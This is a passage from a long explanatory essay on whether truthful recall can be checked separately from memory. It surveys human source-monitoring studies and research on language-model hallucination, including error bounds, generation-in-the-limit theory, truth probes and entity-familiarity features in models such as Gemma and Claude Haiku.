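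Gershman draws on a machine learning method in which one network, the generator, produces imitations of real data and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell the imitations from real data. Gershman suggests that the brain has similar parts, with the discriminator near the midline at the front. A faulty generator would produce odd material, which a faulty discriminator would accept. This is almost exactly the separate-check view, though Gershman calls the discussion "rampantly speculative". The two networks in such systems train against each other, so they are separate but not independent.

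Damage elsewhere in the brain can change how a person feels about a source judgement without making it less accurate. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, a review by Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), describes patients with damage to both parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, who identified sources about as accurately as other people but were less confident. In a person, then, "the check" has at least three parts: a judgement of source, a feeling of confidence and a willingness to act on them.

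### Children and older adults

Children also develop memory, the ability to monitor it and the ability to act on that monitoring at different ages. *Developmental Differences in Subjective Recollection and Its Role in Decision Making* (Selmeczy, Kazemi and Ghetti, 2021) reviews the evidence. Children show some ability to monitor their memories by about preschool age. By six, they recall details more accurately when they say they remember something than when they say it only feels familiar. But in an earlier experiment where children chose which of their answers would count towards a prize, only the nine- and ten-year-olds favoured the answers they said they remembered, although the younger children also had useful information about their own memories.

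In their first experiment, Selmeczy and colleagues separated the feeling of remembering from accuracy. Children aged 6 to 10 and adults looked at pictures of objects and later picked the one they had seen from a pair. Some pairs showed two versions of the same object, such as two apples. Mixed pairs showed the apple they had seen next to a new version of a different object they had seen, such as a butterfly. People were right more often with the two apples, where they had to look for a telling detail. But they said they remembered the picture more often in the mixed pairs, and they also chose to enter those answers for a reward more often. In both children and adults, the choices followed the feeling of remembering even when it didn't match accuracy.

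Monitoring and memory quality can move in opposite directions, which could not happen if monitoring were only a readout of memory quality. This supports the case for a separate check. But it also means that a person can have a working check that leads them to the wrong answers, which weakens the case.

As people age, they lose the ability to say where they learned something faster than the ability to recognise it, according to *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*, and those with the largest loss often also do badly on tests of frontal function. To find out what was failing, Bulevich and Thomas (2012), in *Retrieval effort improves memory and metamemory in the face of misinformation*, showed 48 younger and 48 older adults (average ages about 20 and 74) the first episode of the television series *24*. They then gave them a written summary with some false details.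 Participants first had to answer every question about the episode and rate their confidence. They then reviewed their answers and kept only those they believed.

Forced answers show what people have retained, confidence ratings show how well they monitor it, and the second round shows whether they act on their doubts. In these experiments a more demanding test improved all three, especially on questions where the summary had misled people. Older adults needed explicit instructions before they monitored their memories well and left out wrong answers. They seem to have kept much of the ability but not used it unprompted.

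Bulevich and Thomas also describe an experiment by Colleen Kelley and Lili Sahakyan in which people learned word pairs such as "nurse" and "dollar" and later saw "nurse" with "d____r". The wrong answer, "doctor", comes to mind at once. Older adults were worse than younger ones at recognising such errors and withholding them, and the gap was wider for these deceptive pairs than for ordinary ones.

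A weak check is only one explanation for the problems of older adults. Mitchell and MacPherson report that older people often have trouble binding the features of an event together when they first experience it. They may be unable to say who told them something because they never stored the speaker with the message. In that case, better judgement would help only a little, because they stored too little information to judge from. The same review describes older adults who improved their source memory by forming words or images to link an item with its source, which changed how they stored the information.

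### Training the check in people

Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found in 1989 that changing the question can be enough to improve people's judgements about the source of a memory. People looked at a picture and then read a text that mentioned things not in the picture. Those who answered yes or no to whether each item had been in the picture often accepted items from the text. Others had to say whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither, and the effect of the misleading text disappeared. People had kept enough information to tell the sources apart, but the yes/no question let them say yes to anything that felt familiar.

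This is about the best result possible for the separate-check view, since nothing about the memories had changed. The conditions were easy, though. *And that's the way it was?*, a thesis that repeats the experiment with a week's delay, points out that people read the misleading text immediately after the picture, whereas real witnesses may testify years after an event. The kind of test also matters. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports that an earlier memory test helped people tell sources apart when each item had come from only one source, but left them more confused when some items had appeared in more than one.

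Practice in judging the source of a memory can help young children answer questions about what they saw. Thierry and Spence (2002), in *Source-Monitoring Training Facilitates Preschoolers' Eyewitness Memory Performance*, showed 36 children aged three and four some events live and others on video. One group then practised telling live events from video, while a control group did ordinary recognition practice. All the children then answered 24 questions about the original events, some of them misleading. The children who had practised judging sources did better, although they had practised on different events.

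The improvement did not extend to a harder task. In Debra Poole and Stephen Lindsay's *Reducing Child Witnesses' False Reports of Misinformation from Parents*, 132 children watched science demonstrations and later heard their parents describe some that had never taken place. Training in source monitoring reduced false reports among seven- and eight-year-olds when they were asked direct questions, but it did not help younger children. One difference from the easier task is that the interviewer did not name the other possible source. A preschooler who has learned to choose between "live" and "video" may not think to ask whether a memory came from a parent's story.

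In schizophrenia, the main evidence is a 2012 training study by Karuna Subramaniam and colleagues. Patients spent 80 hours on computerised exercises in perception, memory and related skills. Afterwards they were better at telling words they had made up from words the experimenters had given them, and the more they improved, the more activity they showed in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. Patients who had played ordinary computer games did not improve. However, the patients did not practise judging the source of words during the exercises. The training may have strengthened that judgement directly, or it may have sharpened the perceptions and memories the judgement relies on. Only the first possibility would support the idea of training a check separately.

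A more direct method is to train the brain region. In *Modulating medial prefrontal cortex activity using real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, healthy people tried to raise activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex while a scanner gave them feedback. Perret and colleagues report that this training made them more accurate about the source of items they had imagined. They take this as evidence that the region helps cause good reality monitoring and is not merely active during it.

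In one natural experiment, a lifetime of practice in marking where information came from did not bring the expected improvement in remembering sources. Turkish speakers must choose between two past-tense endings, one for events they witnessed and the other for events they heard about or inferred. Ercenur Ünal and colleagues compared them with English speakers in *Monitoring Sources of Event Memories* (2016). Participants saw either an event or only the visible evidence that it had happened, and later had to say which events they had seen. Speakers of both languages claimed at similar rates to have seen events they had only inferred. They did so more often when the evidence came close to showing the event itself.

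The errors persisted even when participants had to name the specific source, although this requirement had removed the effect of misleading text in Lindsay and Johnson's work. The results probably differ because reading a sentence and looking at a picture leave quite different memories, while an event that someone infers from a photograph leaves much the same visual traces as an event they see in one. Similarly, a language model could learn to add "I read that" or "I infer that" to its statements without becoming any better at telling whether it had read or inferred them.

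### Judging a reconstruction by its own contents

The main objection is that the check has no independent record of what happened. It works from the features that come to mind, which are part of the reconstruction it is supposed to judge. Johnson and Mitchell, who are proponents of the framework, accept this premise and call it a basic tenet that accurate and inaccurate source judgements arise "via the same mechanisms".

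Plenty of evidence shows that imagination can supply the wrong features. *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task* reports that people were more likely to say later that they had seen an item if their visual areas were more active while they pictured it. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled something they had seen or was related to it in meaning, and that they made more errors when they had seen more such objects. Someone who imagines a lollipop after seeing a magnifying glass might recall the magnifying glass's round shape and handle and take them as evidence of having seen a lollipop. In one experiment that Mitchell and MacPherson describe, people made source errors when their brains reproduced the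 activity pattern of the wrong source, so their judgement may have been sensible given what came to mind.

Slow checking has a related weakness, because it relies on general knowledge to decide what is plausible, and that same knowledge may have created the false memory. Johnson and Mitchell mention an experiment in which people who had briefly waited in an office later remembered books that were not there. Asking whether an office is likely to contain books would only have confirmed the error.

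Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that a useful imagination brings some confusion between what is imagined and what is real. To judge whether a couch will fit through a door, a person has to simulate how it would look from various angles, and the simulation is reliable only if it uses what the brain has learned from seeing real objects. A separate system for imagining would need a copy of all that knowledge, which would be very wasteful. The brain instead reuses its perceptual system, so it has to work out whether activity in that system comes from the world or from the brain itself.

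Dijkstra and colleagues consider two simple ways the brain could tell imagination from perception. It could check for fine sensory detail, on the theory that imagination lacks it, but people do imagine some things in detail. It could also check for deliberate control, but images sometimes come to mind involuntarily, and people also exert control over perception when they pay attention. Both clues are useful, but neither is conclusive. They conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that weighs several clues and adjusts the weights to the task, possibly in the same prefrontal circuits that judge whether a faint perception is real.

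So a check can be useful even though recall and imagination share a system. Dijkstra and colleagues take the sharing as the reason people need one. The check only requires features that differ on average between true and false memories, as vividness does in the worked example. Mitchell and MacPherson cite an experiment that found such a difference. The hippocampus, which binds the features of an event together, was more active when people correctly identified the source of a memory than when they got it wrong by borrowing details from a related event. A neighbouring region that deals with context was more active for the errors than for true memories. In other words, the false memories had plenty of context, but it was poorly tied to the item.

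People can also check their memories against outside evidence. Garrison and colleagues give as examples a train ticket that supports a memory and a companion who remembers things differently. Johnson extends the idea to courts, journalists and auditors, who check other people's claims by agreed standards. Such evidence does not depend on the reconstruction, so the objection does not apply to it, but it covers only what people look up.

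The objection does set a limit on what a check can achieve. For Gershman's discriminator, the limit has an exact form. If real and generated material are equally common, the best possible judge of an item *x* gives it a probability of being real of

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)}.$$

With the figures from the worked example, this is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20), or 80%, for a vivid memory, and 62% after repeated imagining. If the generator's output matches reality in every feature, the result is 50% for every item, and more training will not improve it. A better imagination, or a more fluent writer of plausible facts, therefore makes the judge's task harder.

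Some human accuracy also arises before there is a memory to judge. Halamish and colleagues (2012) distinguish "back-end" control, which screens memories after they come to mind, from "front-end" control, which affects what comes to mind. Someone trying to recall what a particular friend said can think back to the conversation, and may then never think of a similar remark made by someone else. Psychologists have studied back-end control much more, but people can regulate both. A check applied only to finished answers would reproduce only back-end control.

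For a language model, the separate-check view therefore depends on whether facts the model has learned differ internally from those it invents. A judge trained on the model's internal states could use even a small difference, like the one between seen and imagined events in people, without any change to how the model recalls. But if "Honolulu" and "Chicago", which draw on the same associations, are also alike in every other respect, the judge can only guess.

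## The case that true and false recall cannot be separated

The opposing view builds on the source monitoring framework's claim that accurate and inaccurate memories arise by the same mechanisms. If one process produces both, a developer cannot add truthfulness as a separate part.

Some people argue that no added check can work, because the checker has the same faults as whatever it checks. Others make the more modest claim that a check relying only on the generator (whatever produces the answers) cannot distinguish true from false recall any better than the generator already does.

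### Useful processes that cause errors

In *Adaptive Constructive Processes and the Future of Memory* (2012), Daniel Schacter argues that many of memory's faults are by-products of processes people need. For example, people imagine future events, such as next week's dinner, by recombining pieces of past ones, which would be harder if memories were fixed recordings. The same process can lead them to remember a detail from one dinner as part of another.

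Alexis Carpenter and Schacter tested this in *Flexible Retrieval* (2017). Participants studied everyday scenes, some of which shared an element. For example, one scene might show a man with a toy and another a boy with the same toy. Participants then had to work out which people were linked, and answered questions about the background of each scene. They were more likely to recall a background detail from one scene as part of the other after a correct inference than after a failed one. This happened only when the background questions came after the inference test, so linking the scenes seems to have mixed them up. The experiment is good evidence that a useful process causes errors, but it leaves open whether something could catch those errors afterwards.

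Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess built a working model of such a process in *A Generative Model of Memory Construction and Consolidation* (2024). One network, representing the hippocampus, stores each event after a single exposure. It then replays the stored events to a second network, representing the neocortex, which learns to reconstruct them and so learns what similar events have in common. Once trained, the second network can fill in a partial memory or imagine a new scene. It also makes the kinds of errors people make. Its reconstructions shift towards the typical case, and when given a list of related words, as in the DRM test, it often "recalls" a theme word that was not on the list.

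The same connections produce both the good reconstructions and the distorted ones, so nobody could remove the distortions without changing the rest. But the design also gives the opposite side some support, because the hippocampal network can keep the details that the neocortical network predicts badly and leave the predictable ones to be reconstructed. A base model has no such division, because it holds predictable and unpredictable facts in the same weights. The simulations used small images and short texts, so they show that a brain built this way would make these errors, but not whether human brains are built this way.

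### Remembering as reliable imagining

In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian argues that to remember is to imagine an event from one's own past using a reliable system, one that usually gets such events right. The system need not use any trace of the event. On his account, someone who has lost every trace of a childhood holiday still remembers it if their memory system builds an accurate picture of it from general knowledge and family stories. Confabulation differs from remembering because an unreliable process produces it, so truthfulness is entirely a property of the process.

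Causal theorists of memory disagree. In *Remembering* (1966), Charles Martin and Max Deutscher argue that a person remembers an event only if the original experience left a trace that helps produce the present memory. They describe a painter who paints a farmyard he believes is imaginary. His parents recognise it as a place he saw just once, as a child. The match is too detailed to be luck, so Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering without knowing it.

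Sarah Robins added an argument from error in *Misremembering* (2016). People who wrongly recall "sleep" do so because they have retained a good deal about "bed" and "dream", so a theory that makes retention optional has trouble explaining why such errors are so close to the truth. Michaelian can answer that a reliable process will sometimes produce errors of this kind. Markus Werning, in *Predicting the Past from Minimal Traces* (2020), accepts that memory generates most of its content but argues that it could not be reliable without some causal link to the experience.

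Werning's point about reliability seems right for arbitrary details, and it matters more here than whether the person with the lost holiday "really" remembers it. A process can be reliable about an arbitrary fact only if it gets information about that fact from somewhere. General knowledge can suggest that a farmyard had a house, but not what colour the house was. Family stories could supply the colour, but then information about that particular house has reached the person by another route.

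### Why base models make errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this point, proving that a base language model will produce errors even if its training data contain none. The proof compares producing a valid text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. To set up the judging task, they imagine a test in which half the items come from the training data, and are therefore valid, while the other half are random picks from *E*. The base model can take this test without further training. It counts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Its error rate as a generator then satisfies

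$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_class is the share of test items it misclassifies. The correction δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and its training data assign to the texts above the threshold.

The proof covers the two ways to misjudge an item. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, all of which counts towards the model's own error rate. The text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, which is why there is a factor of 2. If the model rejects true texts, it gives them a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, which is less than they have in the training data. Since the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the data do, the difference must go to false texts below the threshold.

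Training tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty that training minimises.

For example, suppose the questions are all about birthdays and every answer in the training data is correct. For 80% of the questions, the model gives the right date a probability of 1. For the other 20%, it has no information about the date, so it gives each of the 365 possibilities a probability of 1/365. Each question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364.

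- For the people it knows, the model judges every date correctly.
- For the people it doesn't know, it rejects all 365 dates, because 1/365 is just below the threshold. It is therefore right about the wrong dates and wrong about the true one.
- True dates are half of the test and a fifth of them belong to unknown people, so it misjudges 10% of the items.
- The model and the data both put 80% of their probability above the threshold, so δ is 0.

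The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model occasionally guesses right, so its actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

The main reply is that a model can abstain. In the same example, suppose the model says "I don't know" whenever the date it is about to give falls below the threshold. It then answers 80% of the questions, all correctly. The bound allows this because "I don't know" never appears as an answer in the data, so the model no longer matches them. δ rises to 0.20 and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues make this reply themselves, under the heading that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and the reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says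 hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), an earlier paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, uses "calibrated" to mean roughly that a model's probabilities match how often things occur in text. This differs from calibration as a match between confidence and being right. The abstaining model in the example does not match its training text, yet it is right every time it gives an answer. But a mismatch is not enough to make a model truthful. A model that picked one date for each unknown person and stated it with full confidence would also have a δ of about 0.20, and it would still be wrong nearly a fifth of the time.

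Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*, report that their analysis rules out adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training data as a general cure for hallucination. Writers say they don't know when they lack the answer, so a model that imitates them learns where writers' knowledge runs out, which tells it little about its own gaps. Imitating text does not by itself teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. Post-training could, although most tests of models give no credit for abstaining.

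### Facts that appear only once

One can use the training data to estimate the proportion of birthdays a model cannot know, with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. The chance that the next notice is about someone new is then about 200/1,000, or 20%. If people often appear only once, there are probably many more who have not appeared at all.

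Kalai and colleagues use this share, the singleton rate sr, for facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing other people's birthdays is no help with this one. With *N* training examples, any training method at all will, with a probability of at least 99%, give

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The corrections matter for small collections. With 10,000 examples the third term is about 0.90, so the bound gives no information. With a million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 7.7%, and with 100 million it is 18.0%. They also prove that a suitable method could get down to about 20.1% in this last case while still matching its training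 data, so there the bound is nearly tight.

Even a model that perfectly remembered everything it had read would face this limit, because the limit comes from facts it never read. The number of singletons only indicates how many such facts there are. A check cannot supply the missing birthdays either, though it can stop the model from inventing them.

Later work supports the result, with some qualifications. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the share of novel facts in the training data changed the hallucination rate as predicted. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does so, and notes that Kalai and Vempala's original bound tells us nothing for a large enough corpus without a further assumption about how probable the facts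 are.

The singleton rate also doesn't explain some familiar errors, such as invented references. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as one would expect of facts that appear many times. But publications also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other works' references, and models still invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. If so, these errors come from how the model stores facts from its training data, which is closer to what people usually mean by bad memory.

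### Covering the whole truth

A model could avoid every error by saying very little, and another line of theory asks how much it must leave unsaid to do so. In this work, a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings, which can stand for all the true statements about some possible world. A learner knows a list of candidate languages but not which one is real. It sees valid strings one at a time and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. Theorists call this generation in the limit. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that it is possible for every list of candidates, even an infinite one. This was surprising because a related task, naming the right language, is impossible for most interesting lists.

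However, their learner may produce only a small part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a learner can have both consistency, meaning that it eventually produces nothing invalid, and breadth, meaning that it can eventually produce every valid string it has not seen. A learner without breadth suffers from "mode collapse", a term from image generation for when a system keeps producing the same few kinds of picture.

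An example with whole numbers, adapted from their later work, shows why the two conflict. Suppose the language is either all whole numbers, negative ones included, or all those from some starting point upwards. The learner has seen many numbers, the lowest of which is −5. It can always avoid an error by giving a number higher than any it has seen. Producing −6 is an error if the language starts at −5, but leaving out everything below −5 omits infinitely many valid numbers if the language is all whole numbers. More examples don't settle which language it is, because however low they go, the language might start at the lowest one.

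Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the conflict arises for every list of languages from which no learner could eventually name the right one. Their proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, so it includes language models. A second paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), removed the restriction on the type of system. Letting the learner miss a finite number of strings helps only a little, because the learner still fails for the regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a small fixed memory can recognise and are far simpler than English.

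Negative examples remove the conflict between consistency and breadth. If someone labels −6 as invalid, the learner can identify where the language starts. With labelled examples of both valid and invalid strings, a learner can achieve both goals for every list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for post-training with human feedback, which trains a model on what not to say. It does support this, but only in theory, because the proof assumes that every possible string eventually gets a correct label, and no company can label every possible statement.

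Full breadth is also a lot to ask. The people who took Diamond's guided tour left most of it out of their accounts, and nobody would call them untruthful. Later results suggest that a learner need not leave out nearly as much as they did. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes an algorithm that avoids errors in the limit and still covers a fixed share of the language, whatever the language is. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised the guaranteed share from one eighth to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the other half may appear in the examples before the learner can generate it. If the examples come from only part of the language, the guarantee shrinks in proportion.

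The newest results also complicate the idea that a learner must accept errors to gain coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows the learner to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. This helps with some collections of languages too large to put in a list. For others, no error rate gives more coverage than an error-free learner already has.

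These results hold only after the learner has seen enough examples. There is no limit on how many that might take, and the learner never finds out that it has seen enough. The theorems are therefore little guide to the error rate of any actual model. They do show that a learner can avoid falsehood without reducing what it can say to almost nothing, and that being told what is false helps it in a way that no number of true examples can.

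### Whether a check can work at all

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers an impossibility proof for the strong form of the view. The proof starts with a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. It defines the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. The paper adds that a second model used as a checker is also on the list, so it will be wrong at least once too.

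The argument is valid but shows much less than the strong claim needs. It defines the true answers to contradict the models' answers, whereas a real fact such as Obama's birthplace does not depend on what any model answers. It also shows only that each model makes at least one error, which could mean one error in a lifetime of use. A second theorem raises this to infinitely many errors, but the printed proof uses the remainder of *k* divided by *k* + 1, which is always *k*, so each model still gets only one question whose true answer is defined to contradict it. A different numbering would fix the proof. Finally, the argument requires an answer to every question. Mohsin and colleagues treat a refusal as incompleteness, but a model that refuses some questions can still be truthful.

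In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) use the same setting of candidate languages to study checkers directly. A detector sees examples of valid strings, can ask whether the model would produce any given string, and must eventually decide whether the model ever produces invalid ones. They prove that if the detector sees only valid examples, its task is as hard as identifying the right language, and therefore impossible for most lists of candidates. If it also sees labelled errors, it can succeed for every list. An added check can therefore work in principle, but it needs information that true text alone does not contain.

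The trigram model, a very old kind of language model, shows the difference between checks with and without such information. It predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues have it complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model's only input in both cases is "out of", so it must treat them alike and will be wrong at least half the time. A checker that used only the trigram model's probabilities would also have to guess, while one that used the whole sentence would catch every error. The modest claim therefore holds for the first checker but doesn't apply to the second.

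### Marcus's argument and current models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts the case against separation bluntly in his post *Humans versus Machines*. He argues that human falsehoods have many causes, such as lying, misremembering and carelessness, whereas everything a language model produces, true or false, "comes from the same process of statistically reconstructing what words are likely". (The post is probably from 2024, since comments under it refer to the "late" Daniel Kahneman and Daniel Dennett, who both died that spring.) He adds that models cannot tell truth from falsehood, do not reason reliably and never check their own work, and that the process would produce errors even if the data were perfect. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM*, he says that language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language. He proposes a differently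 structured AI in which facts are "first-class citizens".

Two parts of this case have held up. The experiments on how models recall facts suggest that "Honolulu" and "Chicago" come from much the same steps, and the pretraining bound confirms that perfect data would not prevent errors in a base model. But if the same process can produce very different error rates, knowing that true and false recall share it doesn't tell anyone how truthful a model will be. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for unknown species. The share they classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 correctly gave "NA" for 97.5% of the species.

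Marcus's claim that models never check their work is out of date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and got 1. This could count as checking the answer or as a better way of generating it, and the two are no longer sharply distinct in reasoning models.

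Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler test on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they didn't. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. This separate check worked without retraining the models or giving them new facts, so the strong claim that true and false recall cannot be separated is false.

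The modest claim holds up under the same test. The check catches an invented answer only if the model invents a different one the second time, as it would for a birthday it knows nothing about. About a third of the wrong answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 passed the check, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5, presumably in most cases because the model gave the same wrong answer twice. A model that wrongly answers "Chicago" every time will pass a consistency check, so a better check would have to find some other difference between that answer and one the model knows.

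## Whether models have an internal signal of what they know

A separate check on what a system recalls needs a signal to work from. In people, vivid detail can be that signal. A language model's activations, the vectors it computes while producing an answer, might contain a similar signal that differs on average between answers the model recalls and answers it makes up.

### Early tests of self-knowledge

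In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, answer questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. However, the models tended to find their own answers plausible. On short questions, they judged an answer better when they first saw five of their own attempts, including that one.

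The researchers then tested whether a model could predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The largest model reached 0.864 on new trivia questions.

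The same model, still trained only on trivia, scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing stories. Training it on other tasks too, including story completion, raised the story score to 0.853. The model could evidently learn to predict its success on stories, but had not learned to do so from trivia alone.

Such scores might also reflect a model's ability to judge how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it can answer the question itself. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different texts, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, so much of the signal could be general difficulty. A check could still use this signal, but it would miss the model's errors on questions that look easy.

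In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two models with about 7 billion parameters, then trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, according to *Usable XAI* (2024). *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used simpler and less ambiguous statements, and traced the distinction between true and false to a small group of internal states in LLaMA-2 models.

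In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) reran Azaria and Mitchell's probe on Llama-3.1-8B. It was right about 90% of the time on short factual statements, 73% on ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions and 74% on Wikipedia-style text written by various models. Asking Llama whether each item was true gave 85%, 64% and 60%. The probe therefore detected information missing from the model's own verdicts, especially on text written by a model. Another probe, trained without labels, relied on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It averaged only 57% to 63%, which fits Karbasi and colleagues' proof that a detector needs labelled errors.

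A probe can score well without detecting truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing a character who believes false things, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when comparing right and wrong answers given in the same role. They had learned to respond to features that usually accompany truth in the training examples, such as whether the text follows instructions or is likely. Such a probe stops working when those features no longer accompany truth, as in a plausible falsehood.

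### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The work on names describes one such signal and its effects in more detail. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then examined the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large stock. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing.

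Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them made this distinction for all four types of entity. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The clearest examples were in the middle layers.

The features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the small model, it declined nearly every one of 100 questions about unknown entities, and the same change could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model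 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Two further results bear on whether a check can be separate from recall. The researchers found the features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the assistant made from it. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, which is how one would hope to add a check. But the signal also affects recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the attention heads that fetch facts attend less to the name, so the model both declined more and retrieved less. This resembles front-end control in people, which affects what comes to mind, as much as it resembles a check on finished answers.

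Researchers who traced the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, found that it declines to answer by default. Features for "can't answer" become active in any conversation with the assistant, and an unfamiliar name reinforces them. A familiar name suppresses them, which allows the model to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, it named a sport more or less at random.

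The same mechanism can misfire without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, although the model could not name one of his papers. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made the model decline instead. The model had declined without this intervention when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

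So the signal indicates whether the model recognises the subject, but an answer needs a particular fact about it. Participants in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment also relied on familiarity, until a different question led them to use better information. It is less clear whether a language model's activations also contain something better than familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate in an earlier small Gemma model, a feature active before the answer that separated later errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responded to ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

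These experiments explain only part of the mechanism. The artificial changes had to be very large, about twice the normal size of the whole activation vector in the Gemma work. In Haiku, strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, although its activations contained information about which ones it knew.

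### Errors that look like recall

A test of the signal should separate made-up answers about unfamiliar subjects from mistaken associations about familiar ones. Cheang and colleagues did this for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name.

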